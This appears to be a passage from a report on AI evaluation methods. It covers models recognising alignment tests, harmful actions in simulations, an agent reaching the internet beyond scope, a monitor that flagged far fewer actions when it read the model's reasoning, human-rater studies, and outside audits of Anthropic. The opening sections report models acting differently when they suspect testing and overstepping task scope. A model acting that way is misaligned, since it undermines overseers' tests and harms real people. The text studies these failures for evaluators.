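The later Claude models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they suspected a test of their alignment much more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

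Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of runs its reasoning stated, correctly, that its tool results were fake, so it might have acted differently towards real targets. A model may behave better than it would in use if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, and worse if it concludes that its surroundings are fake. A single figure for "awareness" would combine these two opposite errors.

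Anthropic also ran a simulation of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The rates for the two newer models are far above AISI's, partly because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and its auditor tried to provoke them. In every harmful run, the model had described its surroundings as fake in some respect, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real use.

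Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. An evaluator who discarded such runs would also have discarded the real incident. Automated raters need the same instruction. In Anthropic's own incident, one of the company's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could.

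### Realism against containment

A convincing cybersecurity test needs working websites, ordinary tools and plausible people. The model can harm them if they are real, and it may notice if the evaluator replaces them with imitations. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models became more capable.

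AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access in each evaluation. It is building network controls that allow only the connections a test needs, and monitoring that can block an action during the test. It is also adding checks that the model can solve the task by permitted means, because in some runs a faulty prompt had led the model to conclude that this was impossible. Anthropic's tests before release now include simulated exercises that have no permitted solution, to see whether models will stop.

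Clearer instructions would help, but they can't replace a barrier. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. But when Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of the scope added, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last and in only 40% if three turns of the model's own work followed it.

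Techniques like DISH reduce the conflict because the model works inside real software while the evaluator controls everything that reaches it. Their usefulness depends on the model not noticing that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often.

Even with better simulations, a model could still mistake real use for a test. Anthropic suspects that training in simulated environments may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. The harder simulations are to distinguish from reality, the more often that assumption will be wrong, so evaluators also need to test whether a model avoids harming people who might be real. If a model is careful whenever it is unsure, its test results will depend less on whether it mistook the simulation for real use.

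## The people in the test, as users and as judges

Most of the tests described so far score what a model writes. Whether a person benefits also depends on what they tell the model and what they do with its reply. In many tests, people also act as raters who decide which replies count as failures, and choosing different raters can change the result.

### A model's score and its users' scores

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared how well three language models assessed medical problems alone with how well members of the public assessed them with the models' help. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios and imagined having the symptoms. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after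 themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best action in each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups, each meant to resemble the UK's adult population. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. Separately, the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario with no user involved.

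| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, a difference like that between 46% and 33%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the best action.

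In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. That is about 26 percentage points below their average score when tested without users, probably because users left out information. The rate was at least another 34 points lower in participants' final answers. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16 conversations, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

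Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

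Some of the gap between models and users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also imagining their symptoms, and people in pain might describe theirs differently. Neither point explains why the control group did better, since Bean and colleagues gave it the same scenarios and scored its answers the same way.

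The models' scores on exam questions would not have predicted this result. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

### Newer models and other users

The three models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but they don't know whether users will also do better or whether the gap will widen.

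One later study suggests that a chatbot can get more information from its users by asking for it. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of a Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers compared these lists with diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician. The four questioning versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one, and their top five suggestions included the right diagnosis in roughly three quarters of cases.

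This addresses the first loss of information, between user and model, but not the second, between the model's reply and the user's decision. Breda and colleagues scored the system's diagnoses rather than what users understood or did, and they had no group without AI. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres and colleagues, 2025), from an earlier Google project, found that people with real health questions rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful than an ordinary one. That is encouraging, but people can find a conversation helpful and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

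*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests skip the stage at which patients put their symptoms into words. It cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. When the description said that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases often changed, usually to something less urgent. Real patients do mention such things, but a test case written by a doctor may leave them out.

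Medical training seems to help people use a model. In a randomised trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Results for physicians are mixed in the three randomised trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. The third, from 2026, found that AI help improved diagnosis, but did not find that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

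An evaluator who reports only a rise in average accuracy can also miss a serious new kind of error. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) answered 70.8% of questions correctly without help and 82.6% with a language model. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched to the model's answer 77% of the time if they thought one of its citations supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But when the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept their own answer only 35% of the time if they thought a citation supported the model's answer, compared with 92% otherwise. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have approved a citation because they already liked the answer.

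None of these later studies repeats the Oxford design on a current model, with lay users, a control group and a score for the user's own decision. The exact figures from 2024 are out of date, but nobody has shown that the gap has closed.

### Planning a trial with people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) has 33 guidelines for such studies. Researchers should define the population by its knowledge of the subject and its experience with AI, because "users" is too vague for a reader to know whom the result covers. They should measure both before assigning anyone to a group, then spread each level of experience evenly across the groups.

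The guidelines also call for stronger statistical evidence than usual, a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims. This increases the number of participants needed. For a comparison of two averages, the standard formula is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²,

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The value of z₁ depends on the p-value threshold, and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.3 and an 80% chance of detecting it, the usual threshold requires about 175 people per group and the stricter one about 300. Finding out whether AI helps novices more than experts takes roughly four times as many, or about 1,200 per group.

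Researchers should choose one main outcome before they collect data, try out the tasks on a small sample, and score everyone's work by the same rules. They should also write down how they expect the AI to help and how it might fail. For the election office, a good main outcome would be whether voters can state the correct deadline after using the chatbot. Asking them whether the chatbot was helpful would only measure their opinion of it.

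The groups should differ only in whether they have the AI, and even their software should look the same. In the Oxford study, the control group used familiar websites while the others used an unfamiliar chat window, so the study can't separate the effect of the models from that of the window. But the guidelines also accept people's usual practice as a comparison, and that comparison shows whether the chatbot is better than what people already do, which is what matters to a health service.

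A claim should state the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. For the Oxford study, the claim might be that among UK adults judging written scenarios between August and October 2024, being assigned one of three chatbots cut the odds of naming a relevant condition by about 43% (95% confidence interval 31% to 53%), compared with using their own sources. Extending the claim to real patients, rare diseases or newer models would require more evidence.

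The guidelines combine established practices from medicine, psychology and other fields, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI studies.

### Why raters disagree

In the Oxford study, doctors had settled the right answers in advance. There is no such answer key for whether a reply is offensive, biased or pleasant to read, so evaluators ask raters. When raters disagree, evaluators often take the majority view and discard the rest.

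Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake, or because their experience or values differ. Suppose the election office's chatbot writes, "People with a criminal conviction usually can't vote," and the office asks raters whether this is harmful. One rater passes it because he read too quickly and missed the word "usually". Another flags it because she has a conviction, has regained the right to vote, and knows people who stayed home on election day after hearing something similar. A third passes it because he would rather a chatbot be too cautious than encourage someone to vote illegally. The office improves the test by correcting the first rater's mistake. If it overrules the second, it discards relevant experience, and if it overrules the third, it settles a question of values without acknowledging that it has done so.

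Evaluators can partly separate these causes. They can ask the same rater again later, since an answer that changes at random is probably noise. They can also supply the missing fact, in this case the state's rule, and see whether the disagreement disappears. If careful raters with the same information still consistently disagree, the cause is more likely to be values or experience.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents an early collection of ratings for studying such disagreement. The ratings cover conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the part the researchers analysed most closely, 123 raters in the US each judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. The researchers recruited raters from several age and ethnic groups to compare the groups. In a larger set of 990 conversations, each conversation received 60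 to 70 ratings from people in India and the US.

Most such projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to show how opinion divides. If a third of the population considers a conversation unsafe, a random panel of five will call it unsafe by majority vote about 21% of the time. The rest of the time the panel will pass it, and neither verdict will show that a third of people object.

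Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Excluding such raters is sensible, but a person who sincerely saw nothing wrong in any conversation would look the same as a careless one. The researchers say more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from error. Among the remaining 104 raters, about 60% of judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The conversations were deliberately provocative, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary use.

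### How the choice of raters changes the ranking

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let raters choose the subject as well. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The participants wrote their own opening messages, saw replies from up to four models without knowing which model wrote which, and rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample included 300 people from the UK and 300 from the US, with each group matched to its country's census by age, sex and ethnicity.

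The models' ranking depended on who rated them and what they discussed. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. One model did well on controversial topics but not in conversations without a set theme. Even random samples of 100 people were too small to separate the top ten models reliably. All 21 models are now obsolete, but a ranking of newer ones could vary just as much.

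Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups of participants choosing one model for everyone. Each group picked the model it rated highest, and the researchers measured how much other people liked it. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the US sample was slightly better than when a representative group of 100 Americans chose, but non-white participants were worse off. In the US sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer, so any single choice would have left most people with a model that was not their favourite.

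In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 of the participants, about a third of the total. Each person ranked four models and also rated them on a scale. The two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time, so a good deal of the disagreement between raters would exist even if everyone had the same values. Participants' general views on how AI should behave were steadier. When they saw what they had written on the subject two years earlier, 92% said it still reflected their preferences, though people may be inclined to agree with their own words.

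### Weighting raters to a population

If the panel has the wrong mix of people, an evaluator can reweight it in the same way as a set of test questions. Let W be a group's share of the population and r the share of answers that its raters flag as harmful. The weighted rate is

R = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's answers, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and the two groups are equally large in the population.

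| Group | Raters | Answers flagged | Share of population | Weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10% | 50% | 0.625 |
| B | 20 | 40% | 50% | 2.5 |

The raw rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, and the weighted rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. With this weighting, each member of group B counts four times as much as a member of group A, so the panel gives only about as much precision as 64 equally weighted raters. Having the same 20 people in group B judge more answers would not make up for their small number, because it would still be uncertain whether they are typical of their group.

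The 25% average describes neither group. A second model that both groups flagged 25% of the time would get the same score, although it would be better for group B and worse for group A. The average also hides differences within each group. Group B's 40% could mean that all 20 raters flag two answers in five, or that eight flag everything and the other twelve flag nothing. Nobody can tell from the average whether the two groups object to the same answers, either. If they don't, fixing the answers that bother group B would do nothing for group A.

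A majority vote can hide even more. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B object to each answer, no answer has a majority against it, even after weighting, and the reported failure rate is zero.

Weighting can also work against a minority. If group B is only 5% of the population, the weighted rate is 11.5%, lower than the raw 16%. Even if group B flagged every answer, the weighted rate would rise only to 14.5%. Population weights help estimate how many people would object, but they are a poor guide to whether a product treats a small group acceptably. The evaluator should report each group's rate separately and recruit enough people from small groups to make those rates meaningful.

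### Language models as stand-ins for people

Many researchers now use language models in place of human users or raters, mainly because they are cheaper. Bean and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did. The simulated patients and the real users also tended to name the right conditions in different scenarios.

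In the follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and personal statements and asked it to rank the models as that person would. Averaged over all participants, the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the real ones. This is a fairly easy test, since there were only four models. GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. When it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked their favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held the conversations itself, the figure fell to 32.3%. Its conversations also covered different topics from the participants', and its choices depended more than theirs on where a model appeared on the screen.

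Other studies have also found differences between simulated participants and real people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Differences between groups of people are often interactions, so simulated raters may be least reliable where an evaluator most needs a varied panel. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that GPT-4o differed greatly from real people, partly because people often settle for text that is good enough.

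Evaluators can use simulated people to try out a questionnaire or discard a clearly inferior model. For finer distinctions, they need some real people to check the simulated ones against. The correction by Zhang and colleagues would work here. Members of each group would judge a small random sample of the answers, and a model would judge all of them. Real people may also cost less than evaluators assume. The 530 participants in PRISM-X received £12 an hour for about 52 minutes each, or roughly £5,500 in total before fees.

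### Expert and lay judgement

For questions of fact, such as an election deadline, the evaluator should ask experts or consult records, because most voters may be wrong. Experts can be wrong too. In the SymptomAI study, clinicians who read the transcripts proposed the right diagnosis less often than the AI did, though they could not ask questions of their own. As models improve, evaluators will more often need to check answers against what happened later, such as a confirmed diagnosis.

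A test may also be easier than real life if experts must agree on the answers. The doctors in the Oxford study revised each scenario until the best action was clear to them, so the test left out cases on which competent doctors would disagree.

Laypeople are better judges than experts of whether a reply is understandable. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate AI answers to questions like those patients ask. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more complete and accurate tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. The sample is tiny, but this conflict is plausible because each added qualification makes an answer longer as well as more accurate. Testing what people have understood is better still, since a reader may find an answer clear and yet misread it.

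People are also the best judges of what they like, but their preferences are weak evidence of what is true or good for them. In PRISM-X, every extra 100 characters in a model's first reply raised the odds that a participant would prefer it by 57%. Participants also rated more sycophantic models higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. An evaluator who relied on such ratings to find the model that gives the best medical advice could choose the one that agrees most readily with patients.

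Judgements of harm often need both expert and ordinary raters. In DICES, the expert's verdict differed from that of the majority of ordinary raters in 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of the conversations the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse. Aroyo and colleagues used in-house experts who write the rules for raters, so these experts may have recognised violations that the others did not know about. Alternatively, the majority may have outvoted the people who would have felt the harm. An evaluator can't tell these explanations apart from the totals, but could do so by looking at which raters agreed with the expert and why.

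A toxicologist can estimate how many people a wrong answer about medicines might injure, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to decide for them how much harm is acceptable in return for a useful product.

### Why matching demographics may not be enough

A panel can match the census and still miss the range of opinion. Two women of the same age and ethnicity may disagree about abortion, and only one may have had a ballot rejected. Aroyo and colleagues describe demographic categories as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. They found that some categories influenced safety judgements more than others. In the original PRISM study, people from different backgrounds often asked the same questions but varied in which replies they preferred.

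Two results with language models support the objection indirectly. In PRISM-X, some participants talked to a model given only their demographic details and rated it 52 out of 100 on average. Others talked to a model also given a summary of their stated preferences and past conversations, and rated it 59. Demographics alone seem a poor guide to what people wanted, though the models given only demographics also wrote shorter replies than the others, which lowered their ratings. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) simulated how people change their minds in online debates. The simulations matched real people only when the models received realistic starting opinions.

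The remedy is to ask raters about the experiences and opinions that matter for the test. The election office might ask whether they have voted by post, use a screen reader or have ever had trouble registering, and make sure the panel includes people who answer yes. Weighting by these answers is harder than weighting by age, because the census doesn't record them and the office would need a survey to learn how common they are. Demographic categories are still worth recording, since they can reveal a large difference between groups that nobody thought to ask about.

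The Oxford study and PRISM both recruited their participants on Prolific, and people who sign up for paid online studies may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and income. Weighting can't correct for this if the people who would struggle most with a chatbot never join the panel. Some of these people are easier to reach through organisations that already work with them, and those organisations can also object to the questions in the test.

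## Evaluators from universities and civil society

A charity that helps people vote after leaving prison could help the county election office improve its test as well as find raters. Its staff know which wrong answers stop their clients from voting, and they might notice that the test has no questions about those clients. Universities, journalists and professional bodies can help in similar ways.

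Testers sometimes lack knowledge of the subject they are testing. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Proof News, 2024) describes a test in January 2024 in which testers asked five AI models how to register to vote in Nevada. Four wrongly replied that registration would close weeks before the election. One tester, Nevada's secretary of state, knew that the state had introduced same-day registration in 2019. An engineer could easily have accepted the answers, because they were long and sounded plausible.

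Other knowledge comes from living in a particular society. BBQ, a widely used American benchmark of social bias, has no category for caste, so a provider that relied on it would not think to test for caste bias. When Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked experts from India in 2024 which biases mattered most in their country, they ranked caste first, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

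Outsiders may also be freer to report bad news. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists would suffer from an AI catastrophe like everyone else, but would gain much less from rapid development than a company's employees would.

An external evaluator isn't always independent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as someone outside the team that builds and deploys a system. Read literally, that definition would let one department of a company assess another. Independence is a harder standard to meet, because it requires that evaluators not depend on the provider and be free to reach their own conclusions.

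### From the choice of evaluator to publication

An external evaluation can lose independence or quality at every step, starting with the choice of evaluator. If the provider chooses, it may favour someone friendly, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to stay friendly. An open call avoids this. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a red-teaming exercise, open to all US residents, that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the US standards agency NIST ran in late 2024. (Red-teaming means looking for a model's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave.) But people who volunteer for such an event probably have more free time and more interest in AI than most.

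Anyone can question a public chatbot, but outside evaluators can see internal records and unreleased models only on the provider's terms. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got more access than it had expected when it assessed Anthropic between August and October 2026, but the company could turn down individual requests. An evaluator in that position should publish a list of what it asked for and did not get.

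Providers usually want a confidentiality agreement before they share private material. For METR's spring 2026 review, only a small team within METR received the private documents, and the agreement let Anthropic read the text before publication (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026)). Such terms protect secrets but also stop other scientists from checking the evaluator's reasoning.

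Paying evaluators creates a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's own criteria, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models. Refusing payment also limits who can do the work. Few university departments or local charities could match the commitments of about $71 million that METR raised in six months of 2026.

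A provider can also influence the design of an evaluation. METR's spring review assessed claims that Anthropic had written, so it began from Anthropic's account of the danger. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside evaluators should form their own hypotheses and collect evidence on them, as scientists do.

During testing, outsiders often have less time than the provider's staff and fewer records, so they may be unable to explain what they find.

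The provider should then have a right of reply, because evaluators make mistakes and sometimes test the wrong product. But repeated exchanges can lead evaluators to weaken valid criticisms. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished text on 27 April. It published two versions of its review, one covering Anthropic's report as METR had received it and the other allowing for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Readers can compare them to see which criticisms METR dropped.

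A developer's right to redact an evaluator's report does less harm than a right to veto its publication, provided that the evaluator may say that something is missing. In the spring, Anthropic had both rights and used neither. METR said it wanted to end the general veto. Akinai's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Like Access* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and could no longer veto publication of their risk analysis.

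These steps are in tension, because the evaluators with the deepest access tend to depend most on the provider. The table compares three evaluations on access and dependence.

| Evaluation | Evaluators | Did they need the provider's agreement? | What the public can check | Expertise or representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects, 2024 | More than 40 election officials and other experts | No | Every question, answer and rating | Expertise |
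| Singapore challenge, 2024 | 54 experts in person and 308 people online | Yes | The method, totals and examples | Both, but mainly expertise |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | The equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff | Yes | The main conclusions and a minority of the key evidence | Expertise |

### Election officials as judges of chatbot answers

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organisation Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, ran the test that included the Nevada question. The officials worked in seven teams with AI experts from universities, companies, civil society and journalism. They put 26 questions to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, and each team voted on whether the answers were inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased.

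A majority of raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate, 40% harmful and 38% incomplete. At least one rater found an inaccuracy in 63%, so about one answer in eight was judged inaccurate by some raters but not by a majority. Raters disagreed most about bias.

Local knowledge affected several ratings. Each team asked where to vote in a postal area its members knew. When asked about one in North Philadelphia, where most residents are Black, Gemini replied that no such voting precinct existed. The raters unanimously called this harmful and raised concerns about voter suppression.

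These location questions made up seven of the 26, and Gemini got six of them wrong. The overall error rate therefore depends heavily on how often voters ask a chatbot for their polling place. With only 26 answers per model, an error rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The test is good evidence that the models made serious mistakes, but it gives little indication of how often voters would have encountered them.

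The raters contributed expertise. They included elected officials and members of both main parties, but voters had not chosen them to judge chatbots, and there was no panel of ordinary voters.

The testers used developer interfaces, so they didn't need any company's cooperation. As mentioned earlier, Meta objected that they had therefore tested the wrong product. It added that its public chatbot had answered most of the same questions by pointing to official sources. Proof News replied that many voters use apps that other companies build on these interfaces.

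The test's effects are unclear. OpenAI had promised that January to direct people with voting questions to the website CanIVote.org. None of GPT-4's answers in the test mentioned the site, though the ChatGPT app may have done so. In mid-February Anthropic announced a trial in which Claude would show a link to voting information, but nothing shows that the test prompted this. The link didn't appear in the developer interface that the testers had used.

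The election tests of 2026 were far larger. If four officials each spent a minute on every one of Dewey Digital's roughly 150,000 answers, they would need about 10,000 hours in total. In tests of that size, officials are more useful for reviewing the questions, as they did for de la Fuente and colleagues, and for checking a sample of the grading.

### Looking for bias in nine countries

For the Singapore challenge, IMDA and Humane Intelligence worked with an institute in each of nine Asian countries. The institutes recruited specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Before the event, these specialists supplied examples of local stereotypes and voted on which kinds of bias mattered most. South Koreans included physical appearance among their top three, and participants from Vietnam pointed out that age prejudice there is often against young people.

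In November 2024 the specialists tested four models in English and in their own languages. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would. In one sample prompt, the user doubted whether to keep a new colleague because she might soon become pregnant. Participants flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them, or 60%. An online round in December produced 3,104 flags, of which annotators accepted 1,887, or 61%.

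Of the accepted replies from the in-person event, 69% were in regional languages, and 86% took only one prompt. Both figures describe only successful attempts, so they don't measure how often the models failed. Participants earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and one point for succeeding with three, so the scoring favoured short attempts. IMDA acknowledges that participants may also have been better at finding bias in their own languages. The exercise supports the conclusion that people who look for bias can easily find it without hostile prompts, which is narrower than IMDA's conclusion that cultural bias is "not uncommon in everyday use".

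Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Each country had one annotator for its own language, so that person alone decided the country's borderline cases. In one case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as too narrow, but IMDA thought the reply might be reasonable, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

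The participants drew on their own experience as well as their training, so they were representative evaluators to some extent. But they were highly educated. Japan's six participants came from two universities, a national informatics institute, the Japan AI Safety Institute and a deep learning association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). Such people can explain a stereotype about poor or rural Japanese people without being able to speak for those it hurts. IMDA accepts that a few experts may not reflect a country's full diversity.

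The testing was also not fully independent. AI Singapore, Singapore's partner institute, developed SEA-LION, one of the four models tested. IMDA hid the models' names from participants, which made favouritism harder, but it both promotes and regulates Singapore's digital economy.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a successor in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from seven simulated apps. A participant either obtained the hidden text or did not, so the scoring no longer depended on anyone's idea of bias. But the new task relies more on skill with prompts than on knowledge of a culture. One participant needed 58 techniques and over an hour to get the data in English, but got it with a single simple question in Khmer. This comparison covers only one person and one app, though IMDA staff told GovInsider that safeguards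 that seem strong in English can fail when users switch language.

The first challenge produced a reusable method and data for new benchmarks, and India's national AI programme was considering a similar exercise. IMDA did not report that any developer had changed a model as a result.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic argues in its published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews the arguments. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

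METR saw the private questionnaire and found that it could not support so strong a claim. The crucial question was whether the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. Anthropic also went back to the five employees whose answers implied more risk, but not to the others, so any pressure to reconsider was toward lower-risk answers.

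METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. In a March review of a different Anthropic report, METR (2026) had also relied partly on evidence from weeks of public use. Its main disagreement with that report was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. Evidence from public use is valuable, but it isn't available when a company decides whether to release a model.

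METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

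METR had much more access between August and October. Its staff studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

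This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than it would have liked. The October review had no redactions, but METR had little access. Deeper access the second time meant that METR knew much more, though the public could check less of what it knew.

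METR contributes technical expertise. It has no mandate from the people Anthropic's models affect and does not try to be representative of them, so its reviews can inform the public about a risk but can't show that the public accepts it.

### Reasons to keep tests inside the company

Providers have good reasons not to open every test to outside evaluators. If a test shows that a model can help build a weapon, the record of that test may be dangerous. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Internal staff can also test a model every day while it is in training, without waiting for anyone to sign an agreement.

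Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment. According to Brinsa, he accepted that they made the work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Someone who thinks that AI is already developing too fast might agree on safety grounds. But withholding the details also protects the company's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which reason lay behind a particular redaction.

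Outside evaluators also bring security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes that they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Testers can also cause harm directly, as in AISI's July incident, when agents acted against real people during a test.

Bringing evaluators into the company, as Anthropic has done with METR, partly solves this problem. The data stay on the company's systems, which improves security, and the evaluators can publish their method and verdict without the dangerous details. But they are somewhat less independent because they rely on the company's offices and hardware.

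Expertise is scarce too. METR did not look closely at whether automated AI research is a good early warning for other fields, because it lacked expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Shared methods could let more people carry out evaluations. Kim and colleagues offer interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template, and tested them on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing support. These two trials and six interviews with experts are only early evidence that the method works.

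### Dependence on the provider's goodwill

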